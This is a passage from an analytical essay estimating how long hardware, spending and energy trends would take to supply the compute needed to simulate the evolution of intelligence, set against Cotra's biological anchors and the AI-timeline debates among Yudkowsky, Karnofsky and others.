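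Shulman and Bostrom's rate was still about right for the hardware itself. Epoch AI puts Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and $35 billion in capital costs. It is 70,000 times as fast as the K computer, which cost a little over a billion dollars, so about thirtyfold of the difference comes from spending more money. Another factor of fifteen comes from the type of arithmetic, because the K computer's speed is for 64-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at a fifteenth of its 16-bit rate. This leaves a factor of about 150 for all other improvements in computation per dollar, and their rate would give about 120. The split is rough, since the K computer's cost included designing a new processor and many AI chips are worse than the H100 at 64-bit arithmetic.

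### The largest training run

An evolutionary simulation would be one very long computation, and the closest thing companies run today is the training of a large AI model. According to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's estimates, the largest training run so far produced OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That run used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice the 5 × 10^26 used for Grok 4, the largest on Epoch AI's list in mid-2026.

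These estimates can be far off. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI gives a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way when a developer publishes technical details, a factor of 10 when the sources are less reliable, and a factor of 31 when Epoch has to guess, for instance from models with similar abilities.

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the record for training compute should have risen 6.5-fold in the fourteen months between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, but it rose 1.9-fold. Missing data may explain part of the shortfall, because Epoch AI has no figure for about half of the models it considers notable, including many of the newest leading ones. Companies also don't always use more compute to train their next model. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, probably because market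 pressure left OpenAI no time for a larger run.

Anthropic's recent models suggest the same. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In a LessWrong reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, and guessed that Anthropic's next bigger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

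All these runs are small compared with the computing their developers have. Colossus 2 could perform GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP in about a week at full speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and that experiments took most of the research share in 2024. The size of the largest training run therefore reflects what companies find worthwhile more than how much computing an evolutionary simulation could get.

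### All the AI chips in the world

The world's AI chips totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That average includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT came out, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year. Nobody has published a total for the end of 2026, but these two rates suggest roughly 40 to 50 million H100-equivalents.

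| | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total in one year at full speed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| K computer, 2012 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Largest data centre, November 2026 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^28 |
| All AI chips, January 2026 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^29 |
| All AI chips, end of 2026 (projected) | 4 to 5 × 10^22 | 1 to 2 × 10^30 |

Real programs usually get less than half of a chip's advertised speed, so the figures in the last column are higher than most programs would reach. The hardware in the last two rows belongs to many companies, so nobody could use it as one machine. It is also split between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. SpaceXAI shares even Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. For the "computing available" in the gap formula, 5 × 10^28 FLOP is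 a reasonable figure for a single very well-funded project, and 10^30 is close to the most that the whole world could provide in a year.

### What drives the fivefold growth

Training runs can use more computation because chips deliver more computation per dollar, because developers use more chips at once, or because the runs last longer. Epoch AI has measured the growth in computation per dollar and in run length, so growth in the number of chips must account for the rest.

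| Source of growth | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar of chips | 1.49 times | 0.17 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 times | 0.15 | 21% |
| More money spent on chips in use at once | 2.4 times | 0.38 | 54% |
| Training compute | 5 times | 0.70 | 100% |

Training costs, which Epoch AI finds have risen 3.5-fold a year, provide a check on the last part. A run that lasts 1.4 times as long costs 1.4 times as much with the same chips, so spending on chips in use at once must have grown about 2.5-fold a year, close to the 2.4 in the table. But the measurements cover different periods and the shares are approximate. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, rather than a fifth.

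Only the first row of the table is about better hardware. Growth of 1.49 times a year means a tenfold gain every 5.8 years, slightly faster than the 6.7 years Shulman and Bostrom assumed, but the record is short and uneven. Computation per dollar hardly improved from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was 1.35 times a year, or a tenfold gain every 7.7 years. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing, training compute would grow only about a quarter as fast, on a logarithmic scale, as it has since 2020.

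### Why training runs stay shorter than a year

A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date has to decide when to start. An early start gives the run more time, but a later start allows better chips and better training methods. Suppose that a year's delay makes each month of running g times better in the logarithmic sense, so that waiting t years multiplies it by e^(gt). A run of L years that ends on a fixed date then achieves an amount proportional to:

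**L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1 ÷ g**

Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year and that hardware per dollar improves 1.35-fold. Together, these multiply the training a dollar buys by about four each year, so the continuous growth rate g is 1.4 per year and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the deadline is two years away, a developer who waits sixteen months and trains for eight gets about twice as much training done as one who trains for the full twenty-four.

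Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. On the central estimate, longer runs can add only about 15% more computing before extending them further stops being worthwhile. With the newer hardware improvement rate of 1.49 times a year, the best length is slightly shorter, at 8 months. Developers can now add chips partway through a run, which helps them use a growing budget but doesn't remove the advantage of buying chips later.

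The best run length is longer for a faithful repeat of evolution, because most of the gain from waiting comes from better algorithms for training neural networks, which a simulation that copies natural selection can't use. With hardware progress alone, at 1.49 times a year, the best length is two and a half years. If chips improved only tenfold in 17 years, the rate that manufacturing plans suggest for energy efficiency, it would be more than seven years. Compared with the one-year run Shulman and Bostrom had in mind, these longer runs add 0.4 to 0.9 orders of magnitude of computing, and the programmers have to pay for every extra year.

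### How fast companies can build

The largest training runs have been growing faster than the supply of chips. Their computation has grown fivefold a year and their length 1.4-fold, so the computing power in use at once has grown about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the capacity of all new chips. This is possible as long as leading developers keep taking a larger share of the world's computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's research group and SpaceXAI together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimates. That was around two-fifths of the world's stock, so using all of it would give them only 2.5 times as much, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. After that, Epoch AI points out, their growth would depend on chip production.

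Production relies on few suppliers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all of the processors and that demand still exceeds supply. Each processor also needs advanced packaging and stacks of fast memory, so a shortage of memory delays AI chips just as a shortage of silicon does. Output can still rise quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the chips it ships for Google between the second and third quarters of its 2026 financial year, to 2 million H100-equivalents, by shipping about 65% more chips and using a more powerful design. Some signs suggest that the growth of new capacity is slowing below 2.5-fold, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation.

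Data centres take longer to build than chips, so some of their growth can be predicted. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. The largest site Epoch AI expects by then is Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, with 3.7 million, which implies a doubling time of almost eleven months. These plans can change, however. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as reaching 1.1 million in July, with no larger site until October 2027, but Colossus 2 had 1.5 million by November.

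### How much more anyone can spend

Some companies' spending on computing has grown even faster than training costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

Industry-wide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and the companies that pay for most of it are running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings, and lenders would want evidence that customers will pay enough to cover the debt.

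Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for the output of AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at peak hours. Excess demand gives companies a good reason to build more capacity, but it doesn't guarantee that prices will cover the cost. An evolutionary simulation would be even harder to finance, because it would produce nothing to sell until it succeeded.

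World output is about $120 trillion a year, so even if people spent all of it on AI hardware, spending could rise only 120-fold from its current level of about $1 trillion, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. Spending a tenth of world output, already an extreme assumption, would allow a 12-fold rise, or 1.1 orders of magnitude. New computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. If all AI investment grew at that rate, it would reach a tenth of world output in about five years. Once AI's share of world output stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and at 3% a year a tenfold increase takes 78 years.

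The computing used for a single project could grow by a larger factor than the industry's total. If chips cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, as at New Carlisle, and run at full speed for five years, GPT-6 Astra's training run used about $300 million worth of hardware time. The real cost was probably at least twice that, because chips rarely run at full speed. A government or company that spent $1 trillion on a single simulation would have about three orders of magnitude more computing than the largest training run so far, without any improvement in chips.

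### Electricity

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state. OpenAI reports that its own power use grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power rose about seventeenfold over the same two years, so it got about 1.8 times as much computation from each watt. More efficient chips helped, but most of the increase required more electricity.

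The world generates about 3.5 terawatts on average, roughly a hundred times what AI uses, so electricity allows about as much growth in AI computing as money does. AI could not use all of it while people need light and heat, but the total gives an upper bound for conventional chips without a large expansion of the world's power supply. At the H100's efficiency, 3.5 terawatts would power 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At the efficiency limit that Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, it would power about 10^27 FLOP/s, or 3 × 10^34 FLOP in a year, six and a half orders of magnitude below Cotra's 10^41.

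## How long closing the gap would take

In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the evolution of intelligence would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The K computer supplied 10^16, so the gap was 15 to 28 orders of magnitude. At 6.7 years per order of magnitude, computers would close it in 100 to 188 years, between 2112 and 2200. The reference entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* describes their result as "more than a century of Moore's Law progress", though the low estimate is only about six months more than a century.

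They added that extra or specialised hardware and longer runs could contribute "only a few more orders of magnitude". If a few means three, the wait at the low end of the published range falls to 80 years. With the corrected low end of 10^34, the wait is 100 years again. Their conclusion that a century would not be enough is therefore borderline for the coarsest neuron model and fairly safe for all the others.

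Companies have since used up most of those few orders, because bigger budgets and shorter number formats have already supplied roughly 2.7.

In 2014 a participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* estimated the gap from a budget. The participant valued a successful simulation at about $500 billion, enough to pay for ten thousand very large supercomputers for a year, which would together provide 10^20 FLOP/s. The participant took the requirement to be 10^30 to 10^40 FLOP/s, which left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude that 35 years of hardware progress would reduce to 5 to 15. The book's range goes up to 10^44 FLOP/s, so the largest gap before any hardware progress should have been 24 orders of magnitude.

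The participant thought that better search might close the rest of the gap. At best, gradient descent could cut the computing power needed by ten orders of magnitude, and testing creatures for an hour instead of a lifetime could cut it by about five. Better-chosen mutations could save a few more. The participant gave more than a 1% chance that a clean theory of evolution would have made the project feasible in 2014.

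### The same calculation for 2026

Colossus 2, the largest data centre, could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at full speed. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is 12.3 orders of magnitude larger. The time needed to close this gap depends on which trend continues. Epoch AI measures three of the six trends in this table.

| Trend | Time for a tenfold gain | Years to reach 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
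| Training compute, 5 times a year | 1.4 years | 20 |
| New AI chip capacity, 2.5 times a year | 2.5 years | 31 |
| Computation per dollar, 1.49 times a year | 5.8 years | 71 |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 years | 82 |
| Computation per watt, leading AI chips | 10 years | 123 |
| Energy efficiency, from manufacturing plans | 17 years | 209 |

The first row starts from GPT-6 Astra's training run, which used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving a gap of 14 orders of magnitude. The other rows start from the data centre.

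Simulating so many brains would also require cheap memory, which has improved more slowly than most of these trends. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* pointed out that since 2010 the price of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, has fallen at a rate of about tenfold every 14 years. At that rate, a fall of 12.3 orders of magnitude would take 172 years.

### Why the fast rates cannot last

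The twenty-year estimate assumes that the computation used in training runs keeps growing fivefold a year. The cost of a run has been growing 3.5-fold a year, and training GPT-6 Astra used about $300 million worth of hardware time. At that pace, in a little over ten years a single run would cost more than the world's present annual output of $120 trillion and still be almost seven orders of magnitude short of 10^41. Part of the fivefold growth comes from runs getting 1.4 times as long each year, which would make them more than 800 times as long as today's after twenty years.

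Growth of 2.5-fold a year could continue a little longer before the cost became absurd. If computation keeps getting cheaper at the recent rate, falling prices would supply 5.4 of the 12.3 orders of magnitude over 31 years, and larger budgets would have to supply the other 6.9. Colossus 2 would cost about $75 billion at the price of Amazon's New Carlisle site. A budget 6.9 orders of magnitude larger would be more than 2,000 times the world's annual output, even if the economy grew by 3% a year over that period.

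The two price-performance rates, 1.49-fold a year and a doubling every two years, don't depend on growing budgets, but the efficiency limit of conventional chips allows computation per dollar to rise only about 3.3 orders of magnitude above the H100's level. Computation per dollar would reach that limit in about 19 years at 1.49-fold a year, or about 22 years if it doubled every two years. In either case, a gap of about nine orders of magnitude would remain.

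The first four rows therefore show how long the gap would take to close if only the growth rate mattered, and none of them is a forecast.

### Different requirements and savings

The next table applies the same arithmetic to three other requirements. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses were just above 10^37 FLOP, Cotra's figure is 10^41, and Erdil's is 10^45. The simple-neuron estimate is also roughly 10^45, as is Cotra's figure with four orders of magnitude added for surroundings and bad luck.

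| Requirement (FLOP) | Orders saved | Remaining gap | Years at 2.5 times a year | Years at 1.49 times a year | Years at a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^37 | 0 | 8.3 | 21 | 48 | 55 |
| 10^37 | 5 | 3.3 | 8 | 19 | 22 |
| 10^37 | 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^41 | 0 | 12.3 | 31 | 71 | 82 |
| 10^41 | 5 | 7.3 | 18 | 42 | 49 |
| 10^41 | 10 | 2.3 | 6 | 13 | 15 |
| 10^45 | 0 | 16.3 | 41 | 94 | 108 |
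| 10^45 | 5 | 11.3 | 28 | 65 | 75 |
| 10^45 | 10 | 6.3 | 16 | 36 | 42 |

At a two-year doubling, raising the requirement from 10^37 to 10^45 adds 53 years, and saving ten orders of magnitude removes 66 years. For a requirement of 10^41 with no savings, replacing the two-year doubling with 2.5-fold growth removes 51 years. The three uncertainties are about equally large, so settling only one would still leave a range of decades.

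The shortest waits are the most believable because they end before the trends have to stop. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for six or eight years is possible, though expensive. Any wait in the table that requires more than about twenty years of steady growth would depend on a different kind of computer.

### The energy bill

Energy requirements provide a check that doesn't depend on trends. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would require 7 × 10^28 joules. The world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year from all sources, so the simulation would use as much energy as the world does in roughly 120 million years at the present rate. If H100s could use all the electricity that the world generates, the simulation would take about 630 million years, slightly longer than the roughly 600 million years that animals have had nervous systems.

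More efficient chips would greatly reduce the energy needed. Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips can reach about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. At that limit, simulating evolution would use as much energy as the world uses in about 570,000 years, give or take a factor of five.

The bottom two rows of the next table assume 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP, about one for each logic gate in a 16-bit multiplier. This figure is fairly optimistic. Ho and colleagues allow 30 to 3,000 transistor switches for a 4-bit operation, and if a 16-bit operation takes sixteen times as many, the range is 480 to 48,000.

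| Technology | Energy for 10^41 FLOP (joules) | Years of world energy use | FLOP from one year of the world's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 7 × 10^28 | 120 million | 2 × 10^32 |
| Limit for conventional chips | 3 × 10^26 | 570,000 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 1,000 reliable erasures per FLOP | 3 × 10^25 | 43,000 | 4 × 10^35 |
| 1,000 erasures per FLOP at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^23 | 480 | 4 × 10^37 |

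The last row ignores the energy spent on wires and on preventing random errors, so no real machine of this kind could match it. Even so, it needs nearly five centuries of the world's energy. Every energy requirement is 3,000 times larger for the simple-neuron estimate of 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

Generating more energy helps only up to a point. Even if people could turn all the sunlight that reaches Earth into electricity and run chips at the conventional limit, they would get about 10^39 FLOP a year and need 86 years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

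It is less certain how soon chips will approach their limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that processors, whose efficiency had doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, would reach the limit set by Landauer's principle within 15 to 60 years, or between 2031 and 2076. Progress has been slower than that trend, with Ho and colleagues citing a doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000 and a similar one for graphics chips. At that pace, the remaining 200-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 21 years from the chip's release in 2022, which again points to the mid-2040s.

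Reversible computers are the one known exception, because they don't have to erase most of what they compute. A project that got 1% of the world's electricity for a year would have about 10^18 joules. To perform 10^41 FLOP, it could use only 10^-23 joules per FLOP. Erasing a single bit at room temperature takes more than 250 times as much. No improvement to ordinary chips can make a project of this size work, so it needs either nearly complete reversibility or a much better search.

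### Cotra's forecast of what people could afford

Cotra's report has its own model of supply, which multiplies the computation a dollar buys by the number of dollars someone would spend on one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the model assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years and levels off after a millionfold improvement. It also assumes that spending on the largest run doubles every two years from 2025 until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy. In Cotra's spreadsheet, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025 and can never buy more than 10^24.

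A price that halves every 2.5 years falls tenfold every 8.3 years, which is slower than the rate Shulman and Bostrom used. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains how Cotra thought prices could fall about 144-fold in twenty years, which is close to the 2.5-year halving rate. The estimate is the product of a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, a factor of 6 from designs specialised for neural networks, and three factors of 2 from slower progress itself. When a chip stays competitive for longer, its maker can spread the research costs over more sales, buyers can use it for longer, and factories have time to become more efficient.

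This is a good reason not to assume that prices will stop falling when transistors stop shrinking. However, each of these gains can happen only once. Together, the three factors of 2 supply 0.9 orders of magnitude, which is useful for a gap of two or three orders but makes little difference to a gap of twelve.

The commenter who brought up memory prices also suspected that growing investment had caused some of the fall in computing prices. If so, the price decline should slow once spending reaches its cap, around 2040. Cotra's model treats spending and prices as independent. She considered the hardware forecast the least robust part of her report, and especially unreliable after 2040.

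### The superforecasters' slower forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting events. Some of the questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs for Hadshar, working with the institute, to compare the two in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Just over thirty superforecasters answered each of these questions.

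Their median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, or falls to a tenth in 13.6 years. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million and spending to double every 8.4 years. Cotra had expected a $1 billion run by 2025.

The price forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. The tournament asked for the retail price of a widely used processor, while Cotra included discounts for large buyers and gains specific to machine learning, such as shorter number formats. According to Hadshar, the disagreement over long-run prices is mostly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will make computation much cheaper.

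So far the superforecasters have been too pessimistic. Hadshar notes that a dollar already bought more computation in 2023 than either forecast predicted for 2024 or 2025, though Cotra's updated forecast was closer. Hadshar also notes that a training run had already cost more than $35 million by then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, also finds Cotra's forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar fairly close to the real figures. But these comparisons cover only a few years, so they are weak evidence about 2060, when the efficiency limit will matter and the gains from shorter number formats will have ended.

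### Whether 10^41 becomes affordable by 2100

Under Cotra's assumptions, computation per dollar reaches its ceiling before 2100. One percent of the American economy was about $200 billion in 2020, and at 3% annual growth it reaches about $2 trillion in 2100. That buys 2 × 10^36 FLOP. The table compares this with three variations. The variations that use the superforecasters' numbers extend those trends fifty years past the last forecast date.

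| Assumptions | FLOP per dollar in 2100 | Spending on one run | FLOP affordable | Orders short of 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's prices and spending | 10^24 | $2 trillion | 2 × 10^36 | 4.7 |
| Superforecasters' prices, Cotra's spending | 3 × 10^23 | $2 trillion | 6 × 10^35 | 5.2 |
| Efficiency limit of conventional chips, Cotra's spending | 10^22 | $2 trillion | 2 × 10^34 | 6.7 |
| Superforecasters' prices and spending | 3 × 10^23 | $19 billion | 5 × 10^33 | 7.3 |

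None of these makes 10^41 FLOP affordable by 2100. Whether the halving time is 2.5 or 4.1 years hardly matters by then, because the faster trend stops at the ceiling and the slower one nearly reaches it. The superforecasters' lower forecast of spending matters much more. Hadshar likewise found that, in Cotra's forecast as a whole, the growth of spending was the biggest source of disagreement among the inputs that both sides had estimated.

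Cotra's model nevertheless reaches a 50% probability of affording the evolution anchor in about 2090 and then levels off, according to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*. This depends on a third assumption, that better algorithms halve the requirement every two years until they have reduced it by five orders of magnitude. The requirement is then 10^36, half of what $2 trillion buys. If each trend continued at a steady rate until it reached its limit, the requirement would become affordable in the late 2070s, but Cotra's curves flatten gradually, which makes the date later.

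Her result therefore includes a saving of five orders of magnitude, the same as in the middle rows of the earlier table. Without that saving, the gap would not close this century.

Cotra's price ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the energy limit. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 10^24 FLOP per dollar allows about 3.6 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP, which is a hundredth of the central estimate for conventional chips and a seventh of the energy needed for 1,000 reliable erasures. Cotra had in mind technologies beyond ordinary chips, including optical and reversible computing, and much cheaper electricity would also help. Without such technologies or cheaper electricity, $2 trillion buys only 2 × 10^34 FLOP in 2100, a fiftieth of even the reduced requirement.

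### What the search has to supply

A more realistic estimate of the waiting time gives each period its own growth rate. In this scenario, the largest machine's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year for five years, by which time the machine costs about $1 trillion. Its budget then stays fixed while computation per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, until chips reach their efficiency limit around 2045. By then the machine performs about 10^33 FLOP a year and draws roughly 140 gigawatts, or 4% of the world's present electricity. After that, its computing power can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year.

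These assumptions are generous, since they require chips to become almost free and somebody to spend a trillion dollars on one computer. Even so, hardware and money together supply only 4.4 of the 12.3 orders of magnitude by 2045, and the next order of magnitude takes 78 years.

| Requirement (FLOP) | No savings | 5 orders saved | 10 orders saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^37 | 320 years | 13 years | Possible now |
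| 10^41 | Out of reach | 240 years | 7 years |
| 10^45 | Out of reach | Out of reach | 170 years |

"Out of reach" means that a one-year run would need more energy than the Earth takes in from sunlight. When growth is this slow, starting a longer run earlier would give a result sooner. At 3% a year, the best length is 34 years, which cuts the 240-year wait to about 160 years, including the run.

If the search saves eight orders of magnitude of computation, Cotra's requirement would be met in the mid-2040s, at about the time chips reach their limit. Meeting the simple-neuron estimate by then would take a saving of between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude. If the search saves less, each missing order of magnitude adds most of a century to the wait for a one-year run, unless reversible computing or some other new technology becomes available.

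## What the evolutionary estimate is worth in AI forecasting

Forecasters have mostly used the figure of 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound on the computation needed to build AI. They reason that the best way to build it, whatever that is, shouldn't take more than the blind search that produced us. The bound can be informative even if nobody ever reruns evolution or uses that much computation, but how informative depends on how certain the bound is and what else the forecaster knows.

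### A soft upper bound

Cotra's model estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. It combined six biological anchors, each with its own wide distribution, and assigned some probability to all six being far too low. The table uses the medians from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | What it is based on | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
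| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 65% for all three network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10^37 | |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
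| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is far above every anchor | | 10% |

Together with Cotra's forecasts of prices, budgets and algorithms, this gave a 47% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The evolution anchor hardly affects the 2050 figure. Even if it contributed nothing to the 47%, dropping it and redistributing its weight would raise the figure only to 52%. The anchor matters more for 2100, when the model leaves a 22% chance of no transformative AI. The reserved 10% makes up nearly half of that 22%. The evolution anchor adds another five percentage points, because the computing power it requires has only about an even chance of being affordable by then.

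In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, quotes Cotra's reason for treating such figures as upper bounds. She argued that by the time people can afford one particular route to AI, somebody will plausibly have taken that route or a cheaper one.

Suppose a forecaster knows only that training transformative AI requires between 10^24 and 10^50 FLOP, and considers every order of magnitude equally likely. Training runs have reached about 10^27 FLOP without producing transformative AI, so 23 orders of magnitude remain, and the chance that the next tenfold increase will be enough is 1 in 23, or about 4%. If the forecaster then learns that 10^41 FLOP is certainly enough, only 14 orders remain and the chance rises to 7%. With an upper bound of 10^45 FLOP, the chance would be 5.6%. The upper bound therefore raises the estimated chance of transformative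 AI in the near future, and an error of four orders of magnitude in the bound changes that estimate fairly little.

Using 10^41 as both a ceiling and one of the anchors is slightly odd. If it were a ceiling, there would be no need to reserve 10% for requirements far above it. Giving it its own weight means believing there is a one-in-ten chance that people will need about as much computation as evolution did, although Cotra thought they could improve on evolution in fairly simple ways.

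The estimate is a ceiling only if human designers would do no worse than blind selection. That seems plausible, since designers can copy anything natural selection does and improve on it where they see how, but they would also need suitable surroundings, a genetic code capable of producing good brains, and perhaps some luck, none of which is included in 10^41. They would also need time, because a laboratory given that much computing power tomorrow would have no program ready to run on it. Cotra expected her model to be too optimistic about dates like 2025, because data, testing or regulation could cause delays even when computing was affordable. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates like 2075, because people would probably have found another route by then.

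A ceiling is also useful only if people might reach it. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky wrote that at the rates in Cotra's report, even extreme milestones such as the evolution anchor would probably become affordable this century. Matthew Barnett disagreed in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. He pointed out that the price of computation had been halving about every 3.5 years, not every 2.5, and gave only a 20% chance that the decline would speed up and stay fast. He also noted that the evolution anchor remains out of reach in 2100 under Cotra's conservative settings. Prices have since fallen faster than Barnett expected, but the efficiency limit of conventional chips supports his conclusion about 2100.

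Having 10^41 FLOP would be a reason to expect AI soon, but lacking it is no reason to expect AI late, because 10^41 is a ceiling and the real requirement could be anywhere below it. Shulman and Bostrom's point about a century of Moore's law is therefore only a reply to one argument that AI is near.

### Whether AI will use computation the way biology did

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the 1990s, thinks biological estimates are useless for forecasting. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imagined conversations with forecasters from different decades. One forecaster, in about 2006, adds up the computation done by every brain before modern humans, gets about 10^43 operations, and concludes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, isn't coming any time soon. Yudkowsky says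 he dismissed the figure at the time as ridiculously large.

His main objection is that evolution and engineers use resources too differently for one to guide predictions about the other. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thinks predictions based on computation seem more reasonable only because we know less about how brains compute than about how they use energy.

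He also gives a technical reason why a well-designed program might need far fewer operations than a brain for some tasks. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance can take no more than about a hundred sequential steps. Brains compensate by doing an enormous number of operations at once. A chip can perform billions of steps in sequence, and a fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the other way round.

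The evolutionary figure is too high, and Yudkowsky argues that anyone could have predicted the direction of the error. Rerunning evolution appealed to people because it didn't require knowing how to design a mind. Researchers gain knowledge over time and rarely lose it, so the computing power needed by the most efficient known method should keep falling. Someone in 2006 could have expected a more efficient method without knowing it would be gradient descent.

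Karnofsky replied that Cotra's framework already allows for this. It sets bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it, so a new method that needs less computing power would make AI arrive earlier than the model estimates, as Cotra had written. He suspected that the forecaster of 2006 had meant something similar. He also accepted that the report gives people who expect AI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. He thought it was useful mainly for people who start out thinking that AI is far off and can be ignored.

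Both men think the evolutionary figure is too high, but they disagree about whether it is still useful. Yudkowsky argues that such a figure is a ceiling only if the method works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3. This objection is serious for the neural network anchors, which in 2021 relied on a method that had never produced general intelligence. It is weaker against the evolution anchor because natural selection has produced general intelligence at least once, though nobody knows how much luck that took.

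Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median of about 2050 fit Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict AI thirty years ahead. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away and that others had used the same report to reach estimates of fifteen years or less. He added that Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by about 2010 looked impressive for such an early forecast. If AGI arrives around 2030, Moravec and Cotra will each have been off by about twenty years, with his date too early and hers too late.

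### Whether the forecast only restates Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's whole model amounts to the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and a careful estimate of the amount needed changes only the date when they can.

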